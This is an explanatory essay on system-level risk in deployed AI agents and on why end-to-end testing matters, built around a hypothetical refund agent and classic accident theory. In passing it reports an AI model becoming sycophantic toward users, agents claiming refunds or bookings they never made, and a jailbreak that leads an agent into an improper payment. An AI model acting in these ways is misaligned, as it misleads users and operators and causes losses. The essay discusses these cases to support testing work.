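# System-level risk in AI deployments and the role of end-to-end testing

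## The parts of a deployed AI system and the levels at which it is tested

System-level risk is the risk of harm that depends on how the parts of an AI product work together in a particular setting, not on any one part alone. It can exist even when every part has passed its own tests, so companies, testers and regulators have to ask how much they can learn from the parts and when they need to examine the whole product. They can do the latter with an end-to-end test, which runs the assembled system from a realistic starting input to its final effect and judges that effect.

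According to *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), a large share of the research on testing AI has focused on models alone, although people mostly use AI through the applications that companies build on top of them.

A model is a trained program that takes in text and produces text. In today's assistants it is usually a large language model (LLM). By itself it cannot read a shop's order records or move money. An AI system is the model plus the prompts, software, tools, data, safeguards, infrastructure and human operators that make it usable in one deployment. Singapore AISI likens the model to an engine and the system to the complete product around it. A component is any part of the system, including the model, that someone can build, buy, replace or test separately.

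The distinction between a model and the system around it predates chatbots. *From Models to Systems*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, describes a start-up that sells automatic transcription. Speech recognition is the core of the product, but the company also needs a user interface, storage and queues for the audio, a payment service and monitoring. The chapter's second example, taken from Geoff Hulten, is a toaster in which a learned model sets the toasting time. The model may eventually output a time long enough to start a fire, and more training data makes this rarer without ruling it out. A designer can prevent the fire by capping the time in ordinary code, adding a temperature sensor that cuts the heating, or fitting a thermal fuse, though the toaster will still burn some toast. The same model could be used in a toaster with or without a fuse, so testing the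 model alone can't show whether the toaster has that protection.

### The parts of an agent

An agent is an AI system in which the model's output determines the course of the work. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes simple chatbots because their model does not control what happens next. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent's operation as a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts through its tools and observes the outcome.

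The software that runs this loop is the harness. A language model produces only text, so its request for a $40 refund has no effect until the harness reads it and calls the payment software. The harness then returns the result to the model as new input. Reid and colleagues use a separate word, scaffold, for the additional software that gives the model its tools and memory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms, which is simpler and adequate here.

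The other parts are easiest to see by following a customer's message through a typical deployment. The message first reaches an input filter, which screens it for problematic or sensitive content. The harness then joins it to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company has written for the model, often out of its existing support scripts. If the model needs facts about the company, a search component finds passages in a store of documents and adds them to the model's input (engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Tools connect the model to other software. OpenAI separates data tools, which look things up in an order database, say, from action tools, which change a record or send an email. Before the customer sees a reply, an output filter checks it. In agents, as IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026)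 notes, that filter may also check each tool call before the harness executes it. (IMDA is Singapore's media and technology regulator.)

The remaining parts of the deployment are hosting, the servers on which everything runs; monitoring, the logs and alerts that let staff notice trouble after launch; and human approvers, the employees who must confirm certain actions before the agent can carry them out. To decide which actions need confirmation, OpenAI suggests that developers rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can write data as well as read it, whether its effects are reversible, which permissions it needs and how much money is involved. OpenAI lists "authorizing large refunds" among the actions that the agent should refer to a person, at least until it has proved reliable.

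A chatbot that only answers questions needs fewer of these parts. Each tool that a company adds brings its own software and permissions, often its own supplier, and usually some safeguard against misuse. Errors also become more consequential. In Singapore AISI's example, a general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and an agent may pay the wrong refund or claim an action that it never took. Anthropic points out that an agent also works over many turns and changes its environment, so an early mistake can affect later steps. People also have fewer opportunities to intervene, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cited by Reid and colleagues.

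### A refund agent with six parts

A hypothetical retailer lets an agent handle refund requests. This is an ordinary design. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in 2026, they found customer-service agents of roughly this kind, with a narrow task, a handbook of procedures, a document search and strict safeguards. On a forum for Shopify developers, someone building a support agent asked *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, and proposed a hard cap on each action.

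| Part | What it does | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Takes in the conversation and outputs the next reply or tool call | An outside AI laboratory, on its own servers |
| Agent framework | Serves as the harness: runs the loop, executes tool calls, returns results | A software company |
| Search index | Finds the passages of refund policy that fit a request | The retailer's data team, using policies from its customer-service department |
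| Payment tool | Sends money back to a customer's card | A payment company |
| Content filter | Screens messages in both directions for abuse and personal data | A vendor of safety software |
| Approval rule | Sends any single payment above $200 to a human | The retailer: its finance department sets the limit and its support supervisors approve |

The retailer's own engineers write the system prompt and connect the six parts, which makes the retailer the integrator, the organisation that assembles components from several suppliers into a deployed system. Another company might hire a consultancy for this work or buy a mostly ready-made agent. Reid and colleagues name Microsoft Copilot Studio and Amazon Bedrock Agents among the services that let an organisation obtain an agent without in-house technical expertise.

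*An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) names the roles in such a chain. The laboratory is a producer, a consultancy that does the integration is a partner, and the retailer is a deployer. The customer is both a user and an "affected entity", since the agent's behaviour affects her money.

In an ordinary case, a customer asks for a refund on a $120 pair of headphones. The filter lets the message through. The model outputs a search request, the index supplies the passage on returns within thirty days, and the model outputs a payment request for $120. The rule compares that amount with its $200 limit and lets it pass. The payment tool credits the card, and the framework returns the confirmation to the model, which produces a reply to the customer. If she had sent back a $480 television and the model had requested the full sum, the rule would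 have held the payment until a supervisor approved it.

### The levels of testing

Software testers divided their work into levels long before language models existed. The common reference is ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus for the International Software Testing Qualifications Board's entry-level exam. It lists five levels: component testing, component integration testing, system testing, system integration testing and acceptance testing. ASTQB's *2.2 Test Levels and Test Types*, the American board's page on the same syllabus, explains that in a step-by-step project the conditions for finishing one level are part of the conditions for starting the next. In practice the levels may overlap in time.

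A component test checks one part of the system by itself. To test the approval rule, a tester submits payments of $199, $200 and $201 and checks that the rule holds only the $201 payment. To test the search index, she might enter fifty questions about returns and count how often it finds the right passage. For the content filter, she needs to count both the abusive messages it misses and the harmless complaints it blocks.

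Component integration testing examines the connections between components. The framework has to pass the amount to the payment tool in the unit the tool expects, which might be dollars or cents. When the rule holds a payment, the framework has to wait, and a tester would check what it does if the supervisor doesn't answer for an hour. A team can test the framework and the rule thoroughly as separate parts without running into that case.

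A system test runs all six parts together. Anthropic sketches one for a support agent that handles a frustrated customer's refund. Automatic checks verify that the records show a resolved ticket and a processed refund, and that the agent checked the customer's identity, paid no more than $100 and sent a confirmation message, all within ten turns. A second language model grades the agent's tone and whether its answer is based on the policy it looked up. The test includes the records because an agent's own account can be wrong. An agent can write "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation, and a refund agent can likewise report a refund that was never made. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript (or trajectory), which is the full record of a run, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end.

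System integration testing connects the finished agent to other systems, such as the warehouse software that records which parcels have come back. Acceptance testing, the last level, checks whether the agent suits the people who will rely on it. Support supervisors could work through a day's approval requests and report whether the screen shows them enough to decide. The finance department could check that the refunds match its books. For user trials before launch, IMDA lists simulated users, pilots with early groups, and A/B tests, which compare two versions of an application with real users.

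### Where model evaluation falls

A model evaluation tests the model by itself or in a standard harness, outside any particular deployment. MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, two benchmarks that Singapore AISI mentions, are sets of difficult exam-style questions. For the laboratory, the model may be the finished product, and these evaluations may be among the last tests it runs. For the retailer, the same scores are component results. They cover one of the system's six parts, and someone else obtained them on tasks that have little to do with refunds. Singapore AISI accepts benchmarks as a starting point but warns that a model with strong scores may still fail once a company combines it with its own data, safeguards and search.

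AT*SQA's *How to Test AI-Based Systems*, a short course for testers, adds the input data and the model itself to the usual levels of testing. It also notes that the conventional parts of an AI product still need conventional tests, and that the entire system still needs a system test.

Some model evaluations involve a degree of integration testing, because a laboratory has to run its model in a harness to measure how well it completes long tasks. Anthropic says that an evaluation of an agent covers the harness and the model together. The retailer, however, uses a different framework, tools and system prompt, so the laboratory has not tested the combination that will pay refunds.

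In red teaming, testers try to make a system produce harmful results. Red teaming typically covers the complete system, according to ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026), but testers can also apply it to the model alone. A vendor that says it has red-teamed its product may therefore have tested the complete system or only the model.

AI and software engineering publications also use some of the same words differently. IMDA divides tests into output testing, which treats the whole application as a black box, and component testing, which looks inside. Its component testing includes tests of one part in isolation, as in the older scheme, but also runs of the whole application with one part switched off, which a conventional tester would probably call a system test. Looking inside is useful under either name because an application can give the right answer even when its search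 returned irrelevant documents, and a test of the answer alone would miss that fault. "System evaluation", as Xia, Zhu and colleagues define it, is broader and includes risk assessments done without running the software. System-level assessment is a useful term for this broader activity, meaning any structured examination of the whole system for hazards, whether by analysis, audit or test.

Test results also go out of date. Many chatbots run on a model that stays fixed between its supplier's occasional updates, and ISTQB treats each updated system as a new one that must be tested again. If the laboratory replaces its model in March, the retailer's component results for the payment tool and the approval rule still hold, because neither part has changed. Its system and acceptance results no longer hold, because those tests were run on the refund agent with the old model.

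## What makes a risk system-level

Even if all six parts of the refund agent pass their own tests, the agent can still pay out $350 without a supervisor's approval. Suppose a customer asks to return a $350 coffee machine, and the model outputs two payment requests of $175 each. The approval rule compares each request with its $200 limit and allows both, and the payment tool credits both amounts to the customer's card. The customer receives the right amount, but without the supervisor review that the finance department wanted.

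No part has broken its specification. The retailer instructed the model to settle valid refund requests, and two payments of $175 settle this one. The instructions allow splitting because some customers pay with two cards and need two refunds. The payment tool must send the amounts it receives. The rule must hold any single payment above $200, and neither payment exceeded that. The finance department wanted no customer to get back more than $200 for one return without approval, but no part of the system was assigned to enforce that. This is an interaction failure, a harmful outcome that arises from how components work together even though each behaves as specified.

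The risk of such a failure is system-level because it depends on the combination of the components and their environment and can't be assigned to any one component. The risk comes from a hazard, which is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Here, the agent can make several payments for one return, while the rule applies to each payment separately. On most days this costs the retailer nothing, but it causes a loss when a customer has sent back an empty box and a supervisor would have noticed.

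### A replacement test

One way to tell a system-level risk from a faulty part is to ask whether replacing any one part with another that meets the same specification would remove the hazard. If a programmer mistyped the limit and the rule lets through payments of up to $2,000, a new rule that meets the specification removes the hazard, so the risk belonged to the rule. In the split refund, a new copy of the rule would still pass both payments, and another company's payment tool would still send them.

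The model is a less clear case, because a different model might never split a refund. But the model's specification does not rule out splitting, and the supplier's next update could bring the behaviour back, so the retailer would have removed the hazard by luck. A replacement should therefore count as a remedy only if any part that met the specification would remove the hazard.

The reliable remedy is to change a specification. The rule could add up all payments for the same order, or the payment tool could accept only one payment per return unless a supervisor allows more. Either change affects a single part, but an engineer would see the need for it only by considering the model, the tool and the rule together. The test works only if the assessor uses the specifications that were in force before the accident. Otherwise, the assessor could say in hindsight that the rule should have added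 up the payments, and could reclassify any interaction failure as a component failure in the same way.

The test also has to exclude risks that come from one part's harmful specification. If the payment tool's specification required it to email full card numbers to customers, every conforming replacement would do the same, yet the fault would lie in that one part. So the assessor should also ask whether the parts would be safe in some other ordinary system. A tool that emails card numbers fails this check because it would be dangerous in any system. The $200 rule passes because it works well in a shop where clerks make one payment per return, and it becomes inadequate only when combined with a model that can make two.

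### Perrow and Leveson

The idea that a combination of parts can be dangerous in itself has two main sources. One is *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where much of a reactor's core melted. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) recounts the sequence of failures as Perrow understood it. Moisture from a blocked water filter tripped the valves that controlled the flow of cold water into the cooling system. The backup valves were closed when they should have been open, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have alerted the operators. A relief valve then malfunctioned, and its indicator light gave a false reading.

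In *Accidents, Normal*, his later encyclopedia entry on the theory, Perrow writes that three of the four failures had happened before and that the operators could easily have handled any one of them by itself. In combination, the failures produced misleading readings, and the operators made the situation worse by following their training.

Perrow explains such accidents by two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means there is little slack between the parts, so a disturbance in one soon reaches the others. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand its failure even if it is disastrous. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can take an absent teacher's class and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A nuclear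 plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argues that accidents in such systems are rare but inevitable, and he calls them "normal" because they are inevitable. In his view, extra safety devices do not solve the problem, because they add complexity, which creates new kinds of accident. He recommends that society redesign, scale back or abandon the systems that could cause the worst catastrophes.

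The other source is the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who studied accidents in which nothing had failed. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes one at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all controls as they were and sound an alarm. A signal that a gearbox was low on oil happened to arrive just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were, so the flow of water stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere, even though every part, including the software, had worked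 as specified.

Leveson concludes that safety and reliability are different properties. Reliability is the probability that a part meets its specification over time and under given conditions, and an engineer can establish it for a single valve. Whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it. Safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from the interaction of the parts within an environment. On this account a system stays safe because something enforces constraints on how its parts behave, and accidents happen when that enforcement is missing or inadequate. Software can enforce a constraint, and so can operators, managers and regulators. In the English reactor, nothing ensured enough cooling water whenever there was catalyst to cool. In the refund agent, nothing enforces the finance department's limit on each return. (Leveson later helped to develop a method, STPA, for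 finding such gaps before an accident.)

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) credits Perrow with identifying the two dangerous properties but rejects his conclusion that accidents are inevitable. It argues that he reaches this conclusion because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy, meaning backups and additional safety devices. The paper agrees with him that redundancy can cause accidents. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. But designers can also substitute a harmless material for a hazardous one, separate parts that don't need to be connected, or fit interlocks that block a dangerous combination of actions. They don't have to foresee every path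 to an accident either, just as shipbuilders provide lifeboats without knowing all the ways a ship might sink.

Dulac and colleagues also object that accidents in Perrow's theory always begin with failures. Their counterexample is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed on Mars even though its legs and software both performed correctly. The legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent. The software's engineers had been told that such signals would indicate touchdown, so the software treated them that way and shut down the engines too early.

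Leveson's account fits the split refund better than Perrow's, because nothing in the agent failed and a modest change to the approval rule would close the gap. Perrow's idea of coupling explains why nobody intervenes, since both payments can leave within seconds. The definition of system-level risk also covers Perrow's cases if the assessor applies the replacement test to the hazard and not to one particular accident. Valves that meet their specification still stick sometimes, so new valves at Three Mile Island would have left the plant with the same potential for small failures to combine and mislead its operators.

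### Objections to Perrow's theory

Some organisations do dangerous work for decades with very few accidents, which seems to contradict Perrow. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying them in the mid-1980s and called them high-reliability organisations. La Porte and Consolini (1991), in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, drew on the group's research in American air traffic control, flight operations on the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, and Pacific Gas and Electric's power grid. They argued that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled technology far more reliably than theories of organisation predict. Researchers in this school attribute this reliability to training, learning from near misses, a shared commitment to safety, and backups.

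Dulac and colleagues reply that the Berkeley group chose systems that are neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with carefully limited handovers and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can delay landings or divert its planes. The good record of such systems therefore supports Perrow's diagnosis. Perrow points to Scott Sagan, who compared the two theories case by case in a study of accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system and found the high-reliability theory inadequate. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009) reports that Perrow has also maintained that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an organisation follows high-reliability practices.

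That reply makes the theory hard to refute. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, conclude that it probably cannot be disproved, because a normal accident may still happen however many years pass without one, and because an analyst can define the system so that the same event does or does not count as a normal accident. They would still teach the theory because, even if it is a truism, the people who design and run technology don't act on it. Hopkins is harsher in *The limits of normal accident theory*, arguing that the theory applies to very few accidents, relies on ill-defined concepts, seems wrong in some crucial respects and offers little help with policy.

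Perrow best answers the charge that his theory is vague by citing a study by Wolf and Berniker. They found a way to measure complexity and coupling in petrochemical plants and, by his account, their results supported the theory. Such measurements can show whether accidents are more common in plants that score high on both properties, but not that an accident is inevitable in any one plant, so that claim remains untestable.

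A risk doesn't have to be inevitable to be system-level, but Silvast and Kelman's point about drawing the system still applies. If an assessor draws the boundary around the payment tool and the approval rule, the model becomes part of the environment, and the split refund appears as an unusual pair of inputs rather than an interaction between components. Neither this boundary nor one that includes the model is wrong, but a verdict on whether a risk is system-level means little unless the assessor states which boundary she used.

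### Component failures, attacks and systemic risk

Perrow acknowledges that component failures are far more frequent than system accidents. They can also spread widely, as in Downer's example of an electrical surge that affects an aircraft's wiring. Perrow counts this as a component-failure accident, however long the chain of damage, if the links between the parts are predictable.

A common-cause failure disables several parts for the same reason. Dulac and colleagues report that a Lockheed L-1011 flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had installed new oil plugs without their O-rings, the rubber seals that prevent leaks. Under the replacement test, this is a component failure rather than a system-level risk, because the test only makes sense if the assessor imagines every defective part repaired. Replacing one plug would not have made the aircraft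 safe, but replacing all three with sealed plugs would have removed the hazard. An AI system can lose its backups in a similar way if the same language model both requests refunds and checks them, because one misleading message may cause errors in both steps.

Some accidents come from mistaken engineering knowledge. In 1988, eighteen feet of fuselage tore away from a Boeing 737 on Aloha Airlines Flight 243. Its designers had divided the skin into small panels with straps around them, because they had good reason to believe that any tear would stay within a panel or two. New panels of the same design would not have helped. Downer calls this an "epistemic accident". Such accidents do not depend on one unlucky combination of otherwise sound parts, and Downer expects them to recur because other machines may be designed around the same false belief.

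In an attack, unlike an interaction failure, someone intends the harm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) separates safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety work tries to stop a system from harming its environment, and security work tries to stop hostile people or conditions in the environment from harming the system. Khlaaf adds that safety engineers have to consider the harm done by a system that meets its specification. No one attacks the retailer in the split refund. But a fraudster who learned about the $200 limit could exploit the same gap by asking for two payments, so a single incident can involve both misuse and a system-level risk.

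System-level risk is different from systemic risk. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) traces the term "systemic risk" to finance, where it means the possible collapse of a whole market or financial system. The paper uses it for harm that can affect a large part of society, such as a widespread blackout after an error in an electricity grid run by AI. A retailer that pays some refunds without approval has a system-level problem, but not one that affects a large part of society. Conversely, a defect in one popular model could harm much of society through millions of products, even though the defect is in a single component.

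### Hard cases

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, flight 501, in 1996. Its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, although the new rocket had a different flight profile. A value related to its horizontal speed became too large for the old code to store, and the main and backup computers, which ran the same software, both shut down. Leveson classes the loss as a system accident because the components met their specified requirements, and attributes it partly to overconfidence in redundancy. The replacement test gives the same result, since a different program could also have met the Ariane 4 requirements without being able to handle such a value. The software was safe on Ariane 4, and the danger came from using it on Ariane 5.

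Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed shortly after take-off in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), a review of audits that examine how AI systems fit together, names two integration failures as primary contributors. The manufacturer updated the control software and put it into service without adequate review, and the pilots lacked training in how to counter the resulting errors. A component also failed in both crashes, when one sensor gave a false reading and the software acted on it. But a replacement sensor of the same quality would eventually have given a false reading too, and another crew with the same training would have been just as unprepared. The sensor's failure triggered the accidents, but the hazard lay in the combination of sensor, software and training, which someone was responsible for reviewing.

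A chatbot that invents a refund policy is harder to classify, because the classification depends on what the company required of the model. If the search component found the right passage and the model was required to follow it, the model broke its specification, and replacing it with one that met the specification would remove the hazard. But no supplier can promise that a language model will never invent anything. A realistic specification might allow one invented answer in a thousand, and every model that meets it will still mislead some customers. Whether they lose money depends on the rest of the system, for instance on whether ordinary software checks the reply against the written policy before the customer sees it. So a single invented answer may be a component failure, while the risk that remains at the allowed error rate is system-level. If the company never wrote down what it expected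 of the model, the replacement test cannot classify the failure.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In a plain chat application, the result is usually misuse combined with a component failure, since a more robust model would remove the hazard. But suppose a customer jailbreaks the refund agent and the model requests $190 for goods she never bought. If the retailer knew that some jailbreaks would succeed and still let the model pay up to $200 without any check on the purchase, a different model of the same quality would leave the retailer exposed to the same loss. The retailer would do better to have the payment tool verify the order.

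### Is every accident system-level?

Almost any accident, traced back far enough, involves several people, machines and decisions, so the term "system-level" might seem to exclude nothing. Some safety researchers come close to this view. *The Complexity of Failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) treats failure as an emergent property of complexity and criticises the habit of blaming components. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) makes the related point that harm from AI can build up from several issues that different people each considered minor, and that a change in one component can cause failures in another.

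Perrow uses the term much more narrowly. He examined the Challenger space shuttle, the chemical disaster at Bhopal, the Chernobyl reactor and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and decided that none was truly a system accident, because in each case designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. Leveson looks for the causes of two of the same disasters throughout the organisation. At Bhopal, she writes, years of cost-cutting had removed the refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced the workforce, until any slight error could have led to a major accident.

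These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. An investigator can always find wider circumstances that contributed to an accident. The replacement test checks whether sound parts, built to the existing specifications, would have removed the hazard, and sometimes they would. Why nobody noticed the mistyped limit of $2,000 is a fair question about the retailer's organisation, but correcting the rule removes the hazard, and a tester could have found the fault by submitting a payment of $201, without running the model. Tests with single payments can't reveal the split refund, because the rule responds correctly to each one. A tester has to give the agent a $350 return and add up the refunds that reach the card. According to Davis and colleagues, aerospace certification already requires evidence from tests at the same level as the fault, so a system-level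 fault needs a system-level test.

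## Why the whole is hard to derive from its parts

A tester who gives the refund agent a $350 return and adds up the payments will find the split refund. Predicting that result from what engineers know about the six parts, without running the agent, would save the retailer work, but the argument that they usually can't has five premises: there are too many combinations to examine, the combined effect of the parts is not the sum of their separate effects, a language model has no specification precise enough to reason from, parts change without notice, and the environment is open. Each premise faces a serious objection, and some hold up better than others.

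### Too many combinations

Suppose ten things about the refund agent can vary, such as the model version, the strictness of the content filter, the customer's language and the size of the refund, and each can take four values. There are then 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations. Testing them all at one minute each would take two years of continuous running, and an eleventh setting with four values would increase that to eight years.

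A tester doesn't need to try every combination of ten settings with four values each if failures depend on only a few settings at a time. Ten settings form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 pairs of values in total. Each run covers 45 of them because it fixes a value for every setting, so a few dozen well-chosen runs can cover all 720. There are 7,680 combinations of three values, which is still manageable.

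Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found evidence that one or two conditions are enough to trigger most software failures. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each reported failure. One or two were enough for 97% of the failures in recalled medical devices, 93% in a NASA database, 76% in a web browser and 70% in a web server. Three were enough for at least 89% in each of the four, and no failure needed more than six.

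The NIST result probably holds for the payment tool, the approval rule and the agent framework, which are ordinary software. Their code branches on particular conditions, and few branches depend on more than a handful of them. A language model has no such branches for a tester to count. Customer messages have no fixed list of values to test, and although a tester can sort them by language or tone, the phrase that changes the model's output may fall into none of her categories. The same input can also produce different outputs, so one successful run doesn't show that a pair of values will always work. The NIST result is therefore a reasonable hypothesis for the model, but not an established finding.

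The split refund requires only a refund above $200 and a model that sometimes splits refunds. A tester working through pairs of values would probably have triggered it on the first day, but she would have noticed it only if her test added up the payments. So the million combinations are a weaker reason for pessimism than they seem, at least when a failure is this simple.

### Effects that do not add up

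Suppose an agent takes twenty steps to process a refund, and each step succeeds 99% of the time. If the failures are independent, the refund succeeds with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%. A team could test every step, find each one reliable, and still have an agent that fails on almost one refund in five.

The 82% figure, however, assumes that the steps fail independently. The agent succeeds 99% of the time if all twenty steps fail only for the same unusual customers, but only 80% of the time if no two steps ever fail for the same customer. The twenty test results would be the same in both cases, so the retailer can't tell from them which figure applies.

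An agent's steps are unlikely to succeed or fail independently, because the same model produces the output at most steps and each output becomes part of the next step's input. If the model takes "I sent back two of the three" to mean that three items were returned, the later steps build on that mistake. A later step can also correct an earlier one, for instance when the order database shows that only two items came back. A step's success rate therefore depends on what came before it, and a test that always supplies a correct starting point measures only how often the step succeeds when nothing has gone wrong earlier.

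Combining parts can also make the whole more reliable than any of them. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes to gain reliability through redundancy and consensus rather than by improving individual agents. If three independent copies perform each step and the majority decides, a step that was 99% reliable becomes about 99.97% reliable, and twenty such steps succeed about 99.4% of the time. But this calculation again holds only if failures are independent, and three copies of one model may well misread the same message in the same way. If they always fail together, the success rate for twenty steps falls back to 82%. Engineers have to run the copies on the same cases to find out how often they fail together.

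Even a complete list of each part's effects would not be enough to predict the system's behavior when one part's effect depends on another. A safe version of the refund agent could have a model that never splits refunds and an approval rule that adds up all payments for an order. Replacing only the model with one that splits a tenth of large refunds would let none through without approval, because the rule catches the total. Replacing only the rule with one that checks each payment separately would also be safe, because the original model never splits refunds. With both replacements, a tenth of large refunds would go out without approval, even though neither replacement had any effect on its own.

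Some proposals for measuring AI risk nevertheless add up contributions from components. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe a method for monitoring an AI system while it operates. They define its risk as expected harm: multiply the harm of each possible outcome by its probability, and add the results. They then divide this total among three components:

R ≈ R(D) + R(H) + R(M)

The terms stand for the datasets, the hardware, and the models or algorithms. Each component has a budget, and the monitor intervenes when its estimate for a component exceeds that component's budget.

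Banerjee and Raju call their formula, a sum of three component shares, a deliberately restricted first approximation. They do not claim that the components are causally independent, or that anyone could work out the three shares uniquely from the system's behaviour. Interactions are "absorbed" into the components' shares, in proportions that depend on the rating procedure. The basic version omits outside tools, human oversight and the deployment context, though Banerjee and Raju say that users can add components and interaction terms.

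In the refund agent, the hazard arises from the interaction between the model and the approval rule, and the rule has no term of its own. The monitor would have to attribute the unapproved payments to one of the three components, most likely the model, and might then restrict the model even though changing the rule would be a more reliable fix. One of the paper's theorems gives exact shares, but only if doubling every component's risk rating doubles the total. Split refunds do not meet this condition. Their frequency is the share of large refunds that the model splits, multiplied by the share of orders on which the rule fails to add up payments, so doubling both shares makes split refunds four times as frequent. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that the doubling condition is a modelling assumption and not a universal property of AI risk.

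An additive score can still help an operator decide where to look first. However, it does not derive the whole from its parts, because CENTRY estimates the shares by observing the assembled system.

### "Changing anything changes everything"

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, describes a similar problem in machine learning, which it calls entanglement: "changing anything changes everything". When engineers regularly retrain a model on many input signals, a change in one signal may alter the weight the model gives to all the others, so nobody can improve one input in isolation. The paper adds that improving one model can even make a combination of models worse, if its remaining errors coincide more often with those of the others.

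Each time the retailer changes the text that its model takes in, it does something comparable to retraining the model. The system prompt, the policy passages and the customer's message all arrive as one input, and Reid and colleagues list sensitivity to small changes in wording among the known weaknesses of language models. Suppose the customer-service department adds a true sentence to the refund policy, saying that refunds under $200 reach the card the same day while larger ones take a week. A model instructed to settle requests quickly may now split refunds that it used to request whole, even though the model, the rule and the payment tool are unchanged.

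Changing one part of a system does not always affect the rest. A new colour scheme on a supervisor's screen does not alter how a payment tool credits a card, and a well-designed tool works the same way whichever model calls it. Software engineers have spent decades limiting how far a change can spread in conventional software. Entanglement, where a change to one part affects others, is a problem mainly for whatever passes through the model, because any part of the input can affect any part of the output.

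OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes its practice of testing many small adjustments to training independently, combining them into one model and then evaluating that model. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which "had looked beneficial individually".

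One change added a reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Several such rewards compete during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that scores a model's responses and makes high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. It also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

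The case supports the premise that the effects of separate changes don't add up, with two reservations. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It did not publish results for versions of the model with one change removed, which would have helped show whether the changes interacted or one alone caused the problem. Most of the changes also concerned the training of one component, so the example is partly about entanglement inside a model rather than between the parts of a deployed system.

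A test of the whole system can also miss a harmful interaction if nobody has told the testers which harm to measure. In this case, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the combined model generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. The company began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout.

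### Errors in teams of agents

In multi-agent systems, several language-model agents exchange messages to complete a task. Experimenters can keep the model fixed and change only how the agents work together, which allows more controlled evidence. These systems also have a reputation for multiplying errors.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) examines seven popular multi-agent frameworks. Six expert annotators helped identify fourteen kinds of failure from records of the agents' runs, and the researchers went on to collect 1,642 runs. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. Most of the models they used are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to current products. The kinds of failure may last longer. The researchers argue that better models alone will not remove them, and that even capable individuals fail in a badly designed organisation. In support,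 they report that changing one system's workflow raised its success rate by 9.4%.

Not all of these are interaction failures, however. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the breakdown from an earlier version of the study, with just over 200 runs: 42% of failures concerned specification, such as an ambiguous prompt or a poorly defined role, 37% misalignment between agents, and 21% the checking of results. Only the misalignment failures are plainly about how the agents work together, since an ambiguous prompt may be a fault in one part. A high failure rate also does not show that the combination is to blame, because a single agent might have failed on the same tasks.

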